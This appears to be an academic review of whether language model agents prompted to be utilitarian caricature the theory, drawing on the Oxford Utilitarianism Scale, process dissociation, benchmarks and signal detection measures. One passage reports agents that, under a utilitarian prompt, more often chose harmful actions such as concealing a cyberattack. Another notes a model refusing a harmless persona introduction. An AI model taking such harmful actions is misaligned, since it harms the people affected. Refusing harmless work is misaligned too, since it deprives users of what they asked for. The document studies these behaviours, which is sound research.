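# Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence in language model agents prompted to be utilitarian

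## Utilitarian instructions for language model agents, and the two sides of utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is the view that one should do what produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally. Researchers now write this view into the instructions of AI systems, sometimes in a sentence as short as "you are a utilitarian". The effect of such a sentence on a system's behavior has to be tested empirically, and it may differ between utilitarianism's two main demands.

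Suppose a system is prompted with that sentence and receives two requests. A hospital asks it to approve killing one patient whose organs would save five others. A charity asks it to give up most of its own budget, which would otherwise pay for its computing time, to treat sick strangers on another continent. Under utilitarianism, the system should decide both requests the same way, by adding up the gains and losses for everyone affected, including people who would avoid hospitals once the killing became known, and choosing the option with the larger total. Stories and experiments about utilitarianism mostly feature cases like the hospital's, and much less often cases like the charity's.

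### Agents and their instructions

A language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a goal, tools and the means to act over several steps. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes agents as systems that combine reasoning in language with planning and the use of tools. Experiments on moral behaviour often apply the word to much simpler systems, such as a model that reads the rules of a game and returns a single number.

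Standing instructions go in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a very simple example. The system prompt describes the model as a "generous" decision maker with a partner, the user's message asks it to divide $100, and the model returns the number of dollars that go to the partner. The comparison condition changes only the word "generous" to "selfish".

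A persona prompt assigns the model a role, an identity or a viewpoint. A utilitarian prompt instructs the model to reason or act as a utilitarian, by naming the theory, defining it or giving examples. The prompt in *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) both names and defines the theory. It restricts the model to the classical utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who introduced the theory. It defines the right action as the one with the most well-being and the least suffering across all parties, "counted impartially", and forbids the model to cite duties, virtues, relationships or contracts as its primary reasons.

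Lee and colleagues used this persona in a panel of five to find moral cases on which ethical theories disagree. The models they then tested had no persona, but the panel shows that a few lines of moral theory can shift a model's answers. In the 218 cases they kept, the utilitarian persona disagreed with the deontological persona (which judges by duties and constraints) 166 times and with the care ethics persona (which judges by relationships) 128 times. No pair without the utilitarian persona disagreed more than 75 times. Because the selection kept only cases with some disagreement, these counts don't measure the overall rate of conflict, but they do show that the utilitarian persona differed most from the others.

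### Utilitarianism and its two sides

Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences for total welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the classic version holds that an act is right if and only if its total good minus its total bad exceeds that of every alternative available to the agent. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is slightly inaccurate, because a majority can gain less than a minority loses. If four people gain one unit of welfare each and a fifth loses six, most people are better off but total welfare falls by two.

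A model can easily repeat this mistake. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives a worked example about a library budget, in which the answer "from a utilitarian perspective" favours the busy branches because that may maximize overall use and benefit the greater number of users. This is a good utilitarian reason only if the people who depend on the quiet branches do not lose more than the others gain.

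Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, and rules by the consequences of their general acceptance. They can therefore condemn the killing in the hospital even if it would save lives, provided that generally permitting such killings would do more harm than good. In practice the two views differ less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains that philosophers who judge acts by their consequences almost never advise people to calculate before every act. Most recommend ordinary rules against lying, stealing and harming the innocent, partly because people may stop trusting those who calculate case by case.

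Psychologists divide the theory differently. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, by Kahane, Everett and colleagues, separates instrumental harm (harming some people as a means to a greater good) from impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone's welfare, even when this leaves oneself or those close to one worse off). Classical utilitarianism includes both. It has no independent rule against harming an innocent person when the harm brings about the best outcome, and it doesn't permit people to favour themselves, their family or their compatriots.

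Impartial beneficence demands much more than the typical British donor gives. Kahane and colleagues put the median British donation to charity at £168 a year. Many members of the effective altruism movement pledge a tenth of their income, which on a median salary of about £27,000 would be £2,700, or sixteen times as much. A utilitarian would also want the money to go wherever it did the most good. Kahane and colleagues treat impartial beneficence as the core of utilitarianism, and acceptance of harm as an implication of that core when nothing else restrains it.

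Moral psychology has mostly studied the implication. Its dominant method is the sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known version, the only way to save five people is to push someone off a footbridge. Researchers routinely label the decision to push "utilitarian". But Kahane and colleagues review several studies in which people with psychopathic traits were more willing to make such sacrifices, and no one thinks psychopathy brings a special concern for distant strangers. Someone willing to push may therefore care about everyone or about hardly anyone.

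The same researchers developed a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure the two attitudes. They found that the attitudes were independent in the general public, so a person can easily hold one without the other, but closely associated among moral philosophers.

### Two games

The hospital and charity cases each involve a single decision. Agents that interact repeatedly face a further difficulty because each agent's behavior gives the others reasons to change theirs. Researchers study this with games, which are small formal problems in which each player's payoff depends on what all the players choose. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains that games are used to separate individual incentives from collective welfare.

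In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. The following payoffs are typical:

| Choices | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

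If the points represent welfare, a utilitarian should cooperate in a single round whatever the partner does, since cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. Over many rounds that reasoning can fail. A partner who learns that the cooperation is unconditional can defect every time and collect 5 points a round, which keeps the total at 5 a round. If a credible threat to stop cooperating would persuade the partner to cooperate, the total would rise to 6. Whether a threat works depends on the partner, so a utilitarian has to judge how the partner would respond. Incentive effects are changes in what others do because of how an agent acts or how they expect it to act.

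The public goods game extends the problem to groups. *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses a three-player version in which each player receives one point and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three. If everyone contributes, the pool grows to 4.5 and each player ends with 1.5 points. If one player keeps their point, the pool grows to 3, the two contributors end with 1 point each, and the free-rider ends with 2. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 1.

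Each point contributed therefore leaves the contributor half a point worse off and gives half a point to each of the other two, so the total rises by half a point. Contributing is a small act of impartial beneficence. In larger groups, the gap between the giver's loss and the others' gain can be wider. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes a version in which ten agents share a pool that triples, so each contributed token returns 0.3 to the giver and 2.7 in total to the other nine. In a single round, an agent that counts everyone equally has a strong reason to give, while one that counts only its own tokens has none.

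### The caricature hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that an agent prompted to be utilitarian acts out a stereotype of the theory in three ways. It chooses the sacrifice because the role seems to call for it, even where the harm lowers total welfare (over-enactment). It withholds costly help to strangers that would raise total welfare (neglect of beneficence). It also overlooks incentive effects when it deals with other agents. Here, "caricature" means the combination of over-enactment and neglect of beneficence. In the opening example, an agent that fits the caricature approves the killing without considering the patients who will then avoid hospitals, and it keeps its budget.

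"Too readily" here means more readily than total welfare would justify. An agent that sacrifices one person to save five, in a case with no further consequences, may be applying act utilitarianism correctly even if its choice shocks most people.

Prompting a model to be utilitarian may produce a caricature of utilitarianism. Models learn from text, and if text about utilitarianism focuses on trolley problems as heavily as the psychology experiments do, a prompt that names utilitarianism may lead models to focus on them too. An experiment by Wang and colleagues also suggests a caricature. Their agents could end a task with either a compliant or a harmful action, and the harmful ones included concealing a cyberattack and making needlessly expensive surgical referrals. The share of runs that ended in harm was 70.3 percent with no ethical framework in the prompt and 98.7 percent with a utilitarian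 one. Concealing a cyberattack seems unlikely to maximize anyone's welfare, so the agents appear to have exaggerated utilitarianism rather than followed it. However, a prompt based on virtue ethics also raised the share, to 92.9 percent, so much of the effect may not be specific to utilitarianism. The experiment also didn't measure generosity.

Three other accounts compete with the hypothesis. The simplest is that the agent applies the theory faithfully. It would then accept harm when, and only when, the harm raises total welfare, and make sacrifices of its own on the same terms. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, offer some indirect support. They fine-tuned a small model (gave it further training) on answers revised to fit a consequentialist set of principles, and it came to agree significantly more with consequentialist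 statements than with deontological ones, even when all the safety examples in the training data came from one narrow category. So a model can learn something of an ethical outlook and apply it to new questions. But training is a much stronger intervention than a prompt, and agreeing with a statement requires no sacrifice. The sample statement they print for the utilitarian persona is about strict obedience to moral rules, so it is relevant to the harm side of the theory but not to giving.

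Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safety training may also override the role given in the prompt. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) documents a model that sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing safety policies that forbid stereotypes of vulnerable groups. If a harmless self-introduction can trigger a refusal, a request to kill a patient surely can. Such an agent would reject the sacrifice under any prompt but might still give generously, which would make its profile nearly the reverse of the caricature.

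The remaining possibility is that the agent only follows cues in the wording. Human subjects do something similar when they work out what an experimenter expects and act accordingly, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 studies of simulated societies, in which six recent models tried to infer each study's purpose from its instructions. The models succeeded in 65.2 percent of cases overall and in about 91 percent of cases for public goods and similar resource games. About half of the prompts also imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome.

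The cue-following and caricature accounts can both be true, because a caricature is a pattern of conduct and cue-following is one possible cause of it. An agent might sacrifice people and ignore strangers because it takes its cues from the word "utilitarian". Changing the prompt's wording should show whether this is the cause. If the agent behaves like a caricature when the prompt only names the theory, but stops when the prompt spells out impartial concern, then it was responding to the name.

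### Why the difference matters

Researchers already use agents with moral dispositions to draw conclusions about morality. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) places such agents in a simulated society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and reports from 20 runs that universal and reciprocal morality gave the most stable outcomes while selfishness did badly. Such conclusions depend on the agents behaving as their moral labels describe. A society of utilitarian agents might fall apart because its members kept sacrificing one another, or because free-riders exploited them. If the agents were caricatures of utilitarians, the collapse would be a result of the prompt and would not be evidence for or against utilitarianism.

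Small changes in a persona can be enough to reverse such a result. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, simulated a social network of 500 agents whose personas came from an American election survey. With the full personas, almost no ties formed between supporters of different parties. When the researchers deleted the lines about whom the agent loves and hates, which party it identifies with and how it voted, the share of ties across party lines rose towards the 21.5 percent that an earlier study had found among US legislators on Twitter. The platform's rules stayed the same, and deleting the lines only from the biographies that other agents could see made little difference, so the segregation came from the private instructions.

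Utilitarian models may also affect the people who talk with them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports a test of whether talking with a model that has either utilitarian or deontological principles built in changes people's moral views. If a model caricatures utilitarianism, people who talk with it learn a distorted version of the theory.

No single study appears to have tested all three parts of the hypothesis on the same agents. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts the Oxford questionnaire for language models and covers both harm and beneficence, but it measures stated agreement rather than choices that require the model to give something up. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) combines that questionnaire with sacrificial dilemmas to study models in groups, but it tests the effect of discussion rather than of a utilitarian instruction. Wang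 and colleagues used a utilitarian prompt but measured only harm. Because these studies used different models and prompts, finding that one model harms readily and another gives little does not show that any single agent does both.

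## Measuring instrumental harm and impartial beneficence

Researchers have to measure willingness to harm and concern for strangers separately to find out whether a utilitarian prompt produces a caricature of a utilitarian. The standard sacrificial dilemmas cannot do this because the only choice they offer is whether to harm somebody, with no option to give anything up.

### What sacrificial dilemmas leave out

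Instrumental harm is only part of what Kahane and colleagues call the negative dimension of utilitarianism, which also includes rejecting independent constraints against lying and breaking promises. A person who approves of pushing someone off the footbridge has set aside one constraint in one unusual situation, and may well keep all the others. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers found that people who approved of such sacrifices were no more willing than others to tell a lie with good consequences.

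Approving the push doesn't show impartiality either. Guy Kahane points out in *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015) that egoists also reject conventional moral rules, so rejecting those rules doesn't make a view utilitarian. He cites experiments in which people approved of a sacrifice more often when they stood to gain from it. Approval also depended on whether the people involved were foreigners or compatriots, strangers or family. A utilitarian would ignore these differences unless they changed total welfare.

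Sacrificial dilemmas can therefore badly misclassify people. Kahane and colleagues imagine a psychopath who cares only about personal gain and has no qualms about harming others, and an altruist who gives most of her money to the poor and a kidney to a stranger but recoils from killing one person to save five. The dilemmas would classify the psychopath as strongly utilitarian and the altruist as strongly deontological. They would also wrongly classify a language model as strongly utilitarian if it approved every sacrifice and gave nothing away.

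### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane and colleagues wanted a set of short, specific judgments. They decided against asking people whether they agree with utilitarianism because many people like the principle in the abstract but reject what follows from it.

They began by collecting more than 200 items from earlier psychological studies, but most were variations on pushing someone or diverting a trolley. So they also drew on the philosophical literature to assemble a pool of 94 statements. Eleven moral philosophers reviewed the pool. Some were prominent utilitarians, such as Peter Singer, and others rejected every form of consequentialism. After their comments, 77 statements remained, and 960 people recruited online rated how far they agreed with each.

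The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They found four groups, two of which matched impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. The other two concerned rejecting traditional morality and the permissibility of lying and breaking promises. The researchers dropped both because many people who are not utilitarians reject traditional morality or would lie to help someone. They also tested whether a single "utilitarian" trait could account for the answers, using an index where 1 is a perfect fit and their target was at least 0.95. A one-trait model of the 15 items then under consideration scored 0.29. The final version, with two traits and nine items, scored 0.97.

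Five of the nine items measure impartial beneficence. These include the claims that a person must give up their own leg if nothing else will save another person's life in an emergency, that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when an effective cause could use it, and that people should not favour those close to them. The other four items measure instrumental harm. They include the claims that it is right to harm an innocent person when this is a necessary means to helping several others, and that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would yield the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

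Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as the neutral point, and the researcher averages the ratings within each subscale. Kahane and colleagues advise prioritizing these two averages over the total. The total can hide the pattern described by the caricature hypothesis. A respondent who answered 7 to all four harm items and 1 to all five beneficence items would match the caricature as closely as the scale allows, but their average over the nine items would be 3.67, almost the same as the 3.50 that ordinary people scored in the validation study.

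The scale has gaps. Three of its five beneficence items concern self-sacrifice, and only one concerns favouring people one is close to. None of the nine items tests whether a respondent would maximize in the strict utilitarian sense, which would mean sacrificing 20 people to save 21. The scale also measures judgments rather than conduct, and Kahane and colleagues mention studies in which moral philosophers behaved no better than anyone else.

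### Lay people and philosophers

To validate the scale, Kahane and colleagues gave it to a new sample of 282 people along with other measures. The averages were 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm, both on the "disagree" side of neutral. Only 4 percent averaged 5 or more over the whole scale, so real utilitarian leanings are rare.

The two attitudes were nearly independent. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that neither predicts the other. The correlation was .04 in the sample of 960 and .14 in the sample of 282. They also had different relations to other traits:

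| Measure (282 people) | Correlation with impartial beneficence | Correlation with instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarianism | .37 | .16 |
| Impartial answers in dilemmas about self-sacrifice and favouritism | .50 | .07 |
| Approval of the sacrifice in trolley-type dilemmas | .21 | .32 |
| Size of a hypothetical donation | .40 | .03 |
| Empathic concern | .33 | −.16 |
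| Psychopathic traits | .09 | .30 |

Empathic concern, meaning sympathy for people in difficulty, was associated with higher scores for impartial beneficence and lower scores for instrumental harm. The donation question is the closest of these measures to the charity case in the introduction. Participants imagined that they had received a $100 bonus and could give any part of it to a charity for people in poor countries, and that their employer would double the gift. Those who scored high on impartial beneficence said they would give more. The instrumental harm score, which measures acceptance of harming some people for the good of others, predicted almost nothing about how much they would give.

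Moral philosophers answered very differently, with a correlation of .75 between the two subscales. Kahane and colleagues recruited 81 of them through the mailing lists of research centres, some with utilitarian leanings and some firmly opposed. Just over half of the philosophers were graduate students.

Philosophical training may explain this, because it pushes people to make their views consistent. Kahane and colleagues suggest two ways this might happen. People with strong empathic concern may start from impartiality and come to accept harm as its consequence, while people with little aversion to harm may start by rejecting ordinary moral rules and then adopt impartial concern to replace them. Kahane and colleagues predict that the second group would give less to charity, but they did not test this. Moral philosophy may also attract people in whom the two attitudes already agree. The correlation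 was about as high among the graduate students (.74) as among more senior philosophers (.78), so if training is responsible, it must take effect early.

Utilitarian philosophers are a useful comparison for a model with a utilitarian prompt because the model has the theory in its instructions. Ordinary people do not consult a theory when they answer, so there is no reason to expect their answers to fit one. If an agent applies utilitarianism, its acceptance of harm and its concern for strangers should come from the same principle, as they apparently do in philosophers who hold the view. An agent that scored high on instrumental harm and average on impartial beneficence would resemble some members of the public rather than a utilitarian philosopher.

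The correlation of .75 describes the philosophers as a group, and part of it comes from deontologists who scored low on both subscales. An agent prompted to be utilitarian is better compared with the 19 philosophers who called themselves utilitarians of some kind, who scored higher than their colleagues on both. That group is small, and only 11 of the 81 philosophers described themselves as act utilitarians. A faithful agent also need not answer 7 to every item. The item about harming one innocent person to help several others doesn't specify how severe the harm is or how much the others gain, and a careful utilitarian would want to know both before agreeing.

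### Instructions that move only one score

Kahane and colleagues designed the scale to measure stable differences between people, which leaves open how much a few sentences of instruction can change their answers. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, tested this in three experiments with 970 people in total. In each experiment, half the participants read a short passage praising emotion or intuition, then answered the nine items with the instruction to rely on whichever the passage praised. The other half read a matching passage praising reason.

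| Experiment | Harm score, emotion or intuition | Harm score, reason | Beneficence score, emotion or intuition | Beneficence score, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (263 people) | 3.54 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| 2 (246 people) | 4.00 | 4.45 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| 3 (461 people) | 3.82 | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.28 |

In every experiment, the people told to use reason accepted more harm than the other group, by between 0.45 and 0.73 points. The two groups' beneficence scores hardly differed. The main claim, that the instruction affects the two subscales differently, had clear statistical support in the first and third experiments. In the second it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .076). None of the experiments included a group without a passage, so the results don't show whether reason raised acceptance of harm or emotion lowered it.

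Capraro and colleagues acknowledge the more serious worry that their passages made the purpose of the study fairly obvious, so participants may have given the answers they thought a rational or an emotional person would give. They reply that experiments using subtler methods, such as time pressure, had similar effects on responses to sacrificial dilemmas. That helps answer the worry for instrumental harm, but theirs were the first experiments of this kind on impartial beneficence, so they had no earlier results to compare their beneficence result with.

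The effect is relevant to utilitarian prompts even if demand characteristics explain all of it. A few sentences that never mentioned utilitarianism changed people's harm scores but not their beneficence scores. If a prompt changes a model's scores in the same way, the cause need not be specific to language models. People may also associate hard-headed reasoning with a willingness to sacrifice others but not with generosity, and models could learn this association from what people write.

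### The objection from process dissociation

Some researchers dispute that sacrificial dilemmas reveal so little. *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) responds to *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and others, 2015). Kahane and colleagues compared people's approval of sacrifices with several signs of impartial concern, such as willingness to donate to people in poor countries, and reported either no relation or a negative one.

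Part of the disagreement is about what "utilitarian" means. Conway and colleagues call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophical commitments. They also make an empirical argument. Someone may approve of a sacrifice because they care a lot about saving more people or because they don't mind harming the victim. Responses to an ordinary dilemma don't distinguish these two tendencies, so Conway and colleagues separate them with a technique called process dissociation.

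The technique uses dilemmas in pairs. In one version of the story, the harm prevents something much worse. In the other version the same harm achieves little, so that a utilitarian and a deontologist would both reject it. Researchers then compare how often a person rejects the harm in each version. The utilitarian tendency, U, and the deontological tendency, D, are

U = (share of low-benefit harms rejected) − (share of high-benefit harms rejected)

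D = (share of high-benefit harms rejected) ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose that Anna and Ben both approve of half the sacrifices that would save many lives. An ordinary set of dilemmas would give them the same score. But Anna rejects 90 percent of the harms that achieve little, and Ben rejects only 50 percent. Anna's U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. She dislikes harm but overrides that dislike when enough is at stake. Ben rejects harm at the same rate whether or not it does much good, so his U is 0, and his D is 0.5.

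When Conway and colleagues separated the tendencies in this way, they found that antisocial people had weaker deontological tendencies but not stronger utilitarian ones. They also found that lay people's approval of sacrifices partly reflected a moral concern to minimize harm. Philosophers who identified as utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to endorse the sacrifices, so the dilemmas have some connection with utilitarianism. The validation study of the Oxford scale offers a little more support for this connection, because people who scored high on impartial beneficence were somewhat more likely to approve of the sacrifice (the .21 in the table above). This surprised Kahane and colleagues, who suggested that some of these approvals may reflect a broader impartial outlook.

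In *Switching Tracks?*, Everett and Kahane (2020) concede that process dissociation can identify people who approve of a sacrifice because they care about the outcome. But they deny that this concern is distinctively utilitarian, since nearly every moral theory holds that saving more lives is better. A utilitarian also holds that one must sacrifice 50 people to save 52, and Everett and Kahane know of no evidence that lay people with high U scores agree.

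Their second reply is more damaging. If a high U reflected a general concern for the greater good, it should also predict impartial beneficence. Everett and Kahane report that process dissociation studies found no correlation or a negative one between U and views such as that affluent people should do more for the poor in developing countries. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Conway and colleagues' claim: many people who approve of a sacrifice do want to save more lives in the case in front of them, but this concern doesn't reliably extend to distant strangers. A contribution on moral dilemmas to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out that people may endorse sacrifices for reasons other than utilitarian ones, so agreeing with utilitarian philosophers about sacrifices doesn't make them utilitarians.

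A harm measure for language models should therefore include harms that bring no benefit, since these harms distinguish Anna from Ben. Even a measure that distinguishes them well cannot replace a measure of beneficence.

### Models without a moral prompt

The effect of a utilitarian prompt depends on how the model scores without one. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* provides the most systematic baseline scores on the Oxford scale, but its 15 models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old.

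The researchers first had to adapt the questionnaire. The original instructions labeled only three of the seven points on the scale, and in a preliminary test with a version of ChatGPT, the model's answers shifted with the wording of the instructions. The researchers therefore wrote six versions of the instructions, each listing every option. Some versions used words and others numbers, and some reversed the order of the options or made 7 mean "strongly disagree". Averaging over all six should cancel out a preference for high numbers or for whichever option comes first. Each model responded to each of the nine statements ten times per version, reasoning before each answer, for a total of 540 answers per model.

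| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Four of the 15 models gave contradictory answers to the harm items so often that the researchers discarded their harm scores. Of the other 11, nine accepted significantly less harm than lay people did, and only Yi 6B accepted significantly more. Ten of the 14 models with usable beneficence scores scored significantly higher than lay people. The paper concludes that most models reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence, a combination that matches neither the public's views nor any of the moral theories it considers.

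The conclusion about beneficence holds mainly for the smaller models, as the paper partly acknowledges. On beneficence, GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as lay people, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5 scored significantly lower. The most capable models of the time therefore typically scored low on instrumental harm and about the same as lay people or lower on beneficence.

The scale has only nine items, and they may have been in the models' training data. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 write 110 new statements, asked three experts in utilitarianism to rate them, and kept 90. Nine of the models answered these as well. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than one point between the old items and the new. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 2.02 on the old harm items and 1.73 on the new ones, and 4.01 and 4.48 on beneficence. A Spanish-language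 study of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries also supports the human baseline, which came from a sample of 282. It found averages of 3.88 for beneficence and 3.38 for harm.

When a model declined to answer, the researchers recorded a 0, which is below the lowest point on the scale. They describe their averages as covering all 540 responses, which may include these zeros. If so, a model that often refused to discuss torture would appear to reject it more strongly than it did.

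Later work has tended to use the questionnaire for other purposes. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* applies it to models that deliberate in groups, and *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses six of its items to condition models towards utilitarianism. The more informative evidence on recent models without a moral prompt comes from trolley problems, so it covers only instrumental harm.

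Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found that an OpenAI model trained to reason at length gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which lacked that training. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined this finding by varying the wording of the questions put to four OpenAI models. In the trolley case, where one can divert a runaway trolley away from several people and onto one, GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers because requests for advice ("Should I…?") triggered safety refusals. When asked whether diverting the trolley is morally permissible, all four models converged on the utilitarian answer. In the footbridge case, where one can stop the trolley only by pushing someone into its path, the reasoning models tended to give more utilitarian answers than the others, but they often refused to answer or rejected the push.

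A low harm score may reflect a model's reluctance to give advice about killing rather than a moral objection to it. A utilitarian prompt may turn a request for advice into a question about what a theory implies, and the model may then stop refusing even though its moral outlook has not changed. Researchers can check for this by including a comparison prompt that changes the question in the same way but names a different theory or none.

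The baseline also limits how far each score can move. Gemini Pro 1.0 started at 1.65 on harm and 5.82 on beneficence, so it could rise by 5.35 points on harm but only 1.18 on beneficence. If a utilitarian prompt took it to 6 on both, its harm score would rise by 4.35 points and its beneficence score by 0.18. The changes alone would suggest that the prompt had taught the model that utilitarianism is about hurting people, although its final scores would be those of a consistent utilitarian. Claude 3 Opus started near 3 on both and had about equal room to rise on each, so a jump in its harm score alone would be much better evidence of a caricature of utilitarianism.

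## How to tell a faithful utilitarian from a caricature

A faithful utilitarian agent can score high on instrumental harm, because utilitarianism sometimes requires sacrificing someone. The utilitarian philosophers who answered the Oxford scale accepted more harm than the other philosophers did. Suppose a utilitarian prompt raises the share of sacrifices that an agent approves from 30 to 90 percent. The agent may be applying the theory, or treating the prompt as permission to hurt people. To tell which, a researcher needs cases where the theory forbids the harm and cases where it demands generosity.

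### Four kinds of case

For each case, let D be total welfare if the agent acts minus total welfare if it doesn't. The totals cover everyone affected, so D includes side effects. In the hospital case from the introduction, with welfare counted in lives, killing one patient to save five gives D = 5 − 1 = 4 if there are no other effects. If the news frightens people away from hospitals and ten of them die of untreated illness, D = 5 − 1 − 10 = −6. A utilitarian should approve the killing in the first version and refuse it in the second.

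The act can be a harm or a costly form of help, and D can be above or below zero, which makes four kinds of case. Call them justified harm, unjustified harm, worthwhile help and wasteful help, where "justified" means justified by utilitarian standards. In these terms, over-enactment is choosing an unjustified harm, and neglect of beneficence is withholding worthwhile help. Four simple agents would behave as follows:

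| Agent | Justified harm (D > 0) | Unjustified harm (D < 0) | Worthwhile help (D > 0) | Wasteful help (D < 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful utilitarian | Harms | Refrains | Helps | Refrains |
| Caricature | Harms | Harms | Refrains | Refrains |
| Generous agent that refuses all harm | Refrains | Refrains | Helps | Refrains |
| Agent that agrees to everything | Harms | Harms | Helps | Helps |

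Ordinary sacrificial dilemmas mostly cover justified harm, where the faithful utilitarian and the caricature do the same thing. Adding a question about donations would separate those two, but the agent that agrees to everything would still pass as a utilitarian unless the test also included cases with a negative D.

When the agent in a help case is a language model, giving up computing time lowers total welfare only if somebody loses by it, and it is an open question whether the model has any welfare to lose. If it has none, and its budget serves nobody else, any gift that does some good has a positive D, so wasteful help can't occur. Researchers can avoid this by making the loss fall on people the agent works for. Suppose the agent's budget also pays for a clinic's appointment system. Giving the money to sick strangers is worthwhile if the strangers gain more than the clinic's patients lose,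 and wasteful if they gain less. The patients stand in for the people close to the agent, whom it must not favour under impartial beneficence.

Psychologists already have sets of dilemmas with a similar design. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews work with the CNI model, which separates three influences on moral judgment: consequences, norms, and a general preference for inaction. Each story comes in four versions. In two versions of one story, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading only by giving an infected student a drug whose side effects will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, so changing this one detail changes the sign of D. In the remaining two versions, the student will die unless she goes home for treatment, but taking her out of quarantine may spread the virus, which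 is again either deadly or mild.

In the four kinds of case above, harming and helping both require action, so an agent that never acts would look both averse to harm and ungenerous. The quarantine versions address the same problem. In them, the student dies if the respondent does nothing, so a respondent who never acts no longer looks like someone who respects the rule against killing. A test for language models should also include harms that come from standing by. Gawronski and Ng suggest a footbridge case in which a man is about to fall in front of the trolley and an onlooker could grab his arm, but letting him fall would save five people. Their dilemmas cannot replace the help cases, because the hospital director gives up nothing.

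### Sensitivity and criterion

Unlike the agents in the table, real agents usually approve some of the justified harms and some of the unjustified ones, and a prompt may change both proportions. Signal detection theory offers a way to interpret these changes. It assumes that a person weighs noisy evidence and answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates cases where "yes" is right from cases where it is wrong. The criterion is the position of the threshold, which determines how readily the person says "yes".

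For harm cases, a hit is choosing a justified harm and a false alarm is choosing an unjustified one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The sensitivity d' is 0 for an agent that can't tell justified from unjustified harms, and grows as the agent gets better at telling them apart. The criterion c is positive for an agent reluctant to harm and negative for one ready to harm.

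An invented example shows why the two measures matter:

| Agent | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the utilitarian prompt | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| With the utilitarian prompt | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Faithful utilitarian | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |

Without the prompt, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76 and c is 1.80 ÷ 2 = 0.90. With the prompt, d' is the same and c changes sign, which means the agent has become much more willing to do harm but no better at telling when harm helps.

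A test that used only justified harms would miss this, since the prompted agent and the faithful one both approve 90 percent of them. Overall accuracy isn't much better. If half the cases are justified harms, the agent answers 60 percent correctly both before and after the prompt, even though its mistakes have changed from refusing useful sacrifices to approving useless ones.

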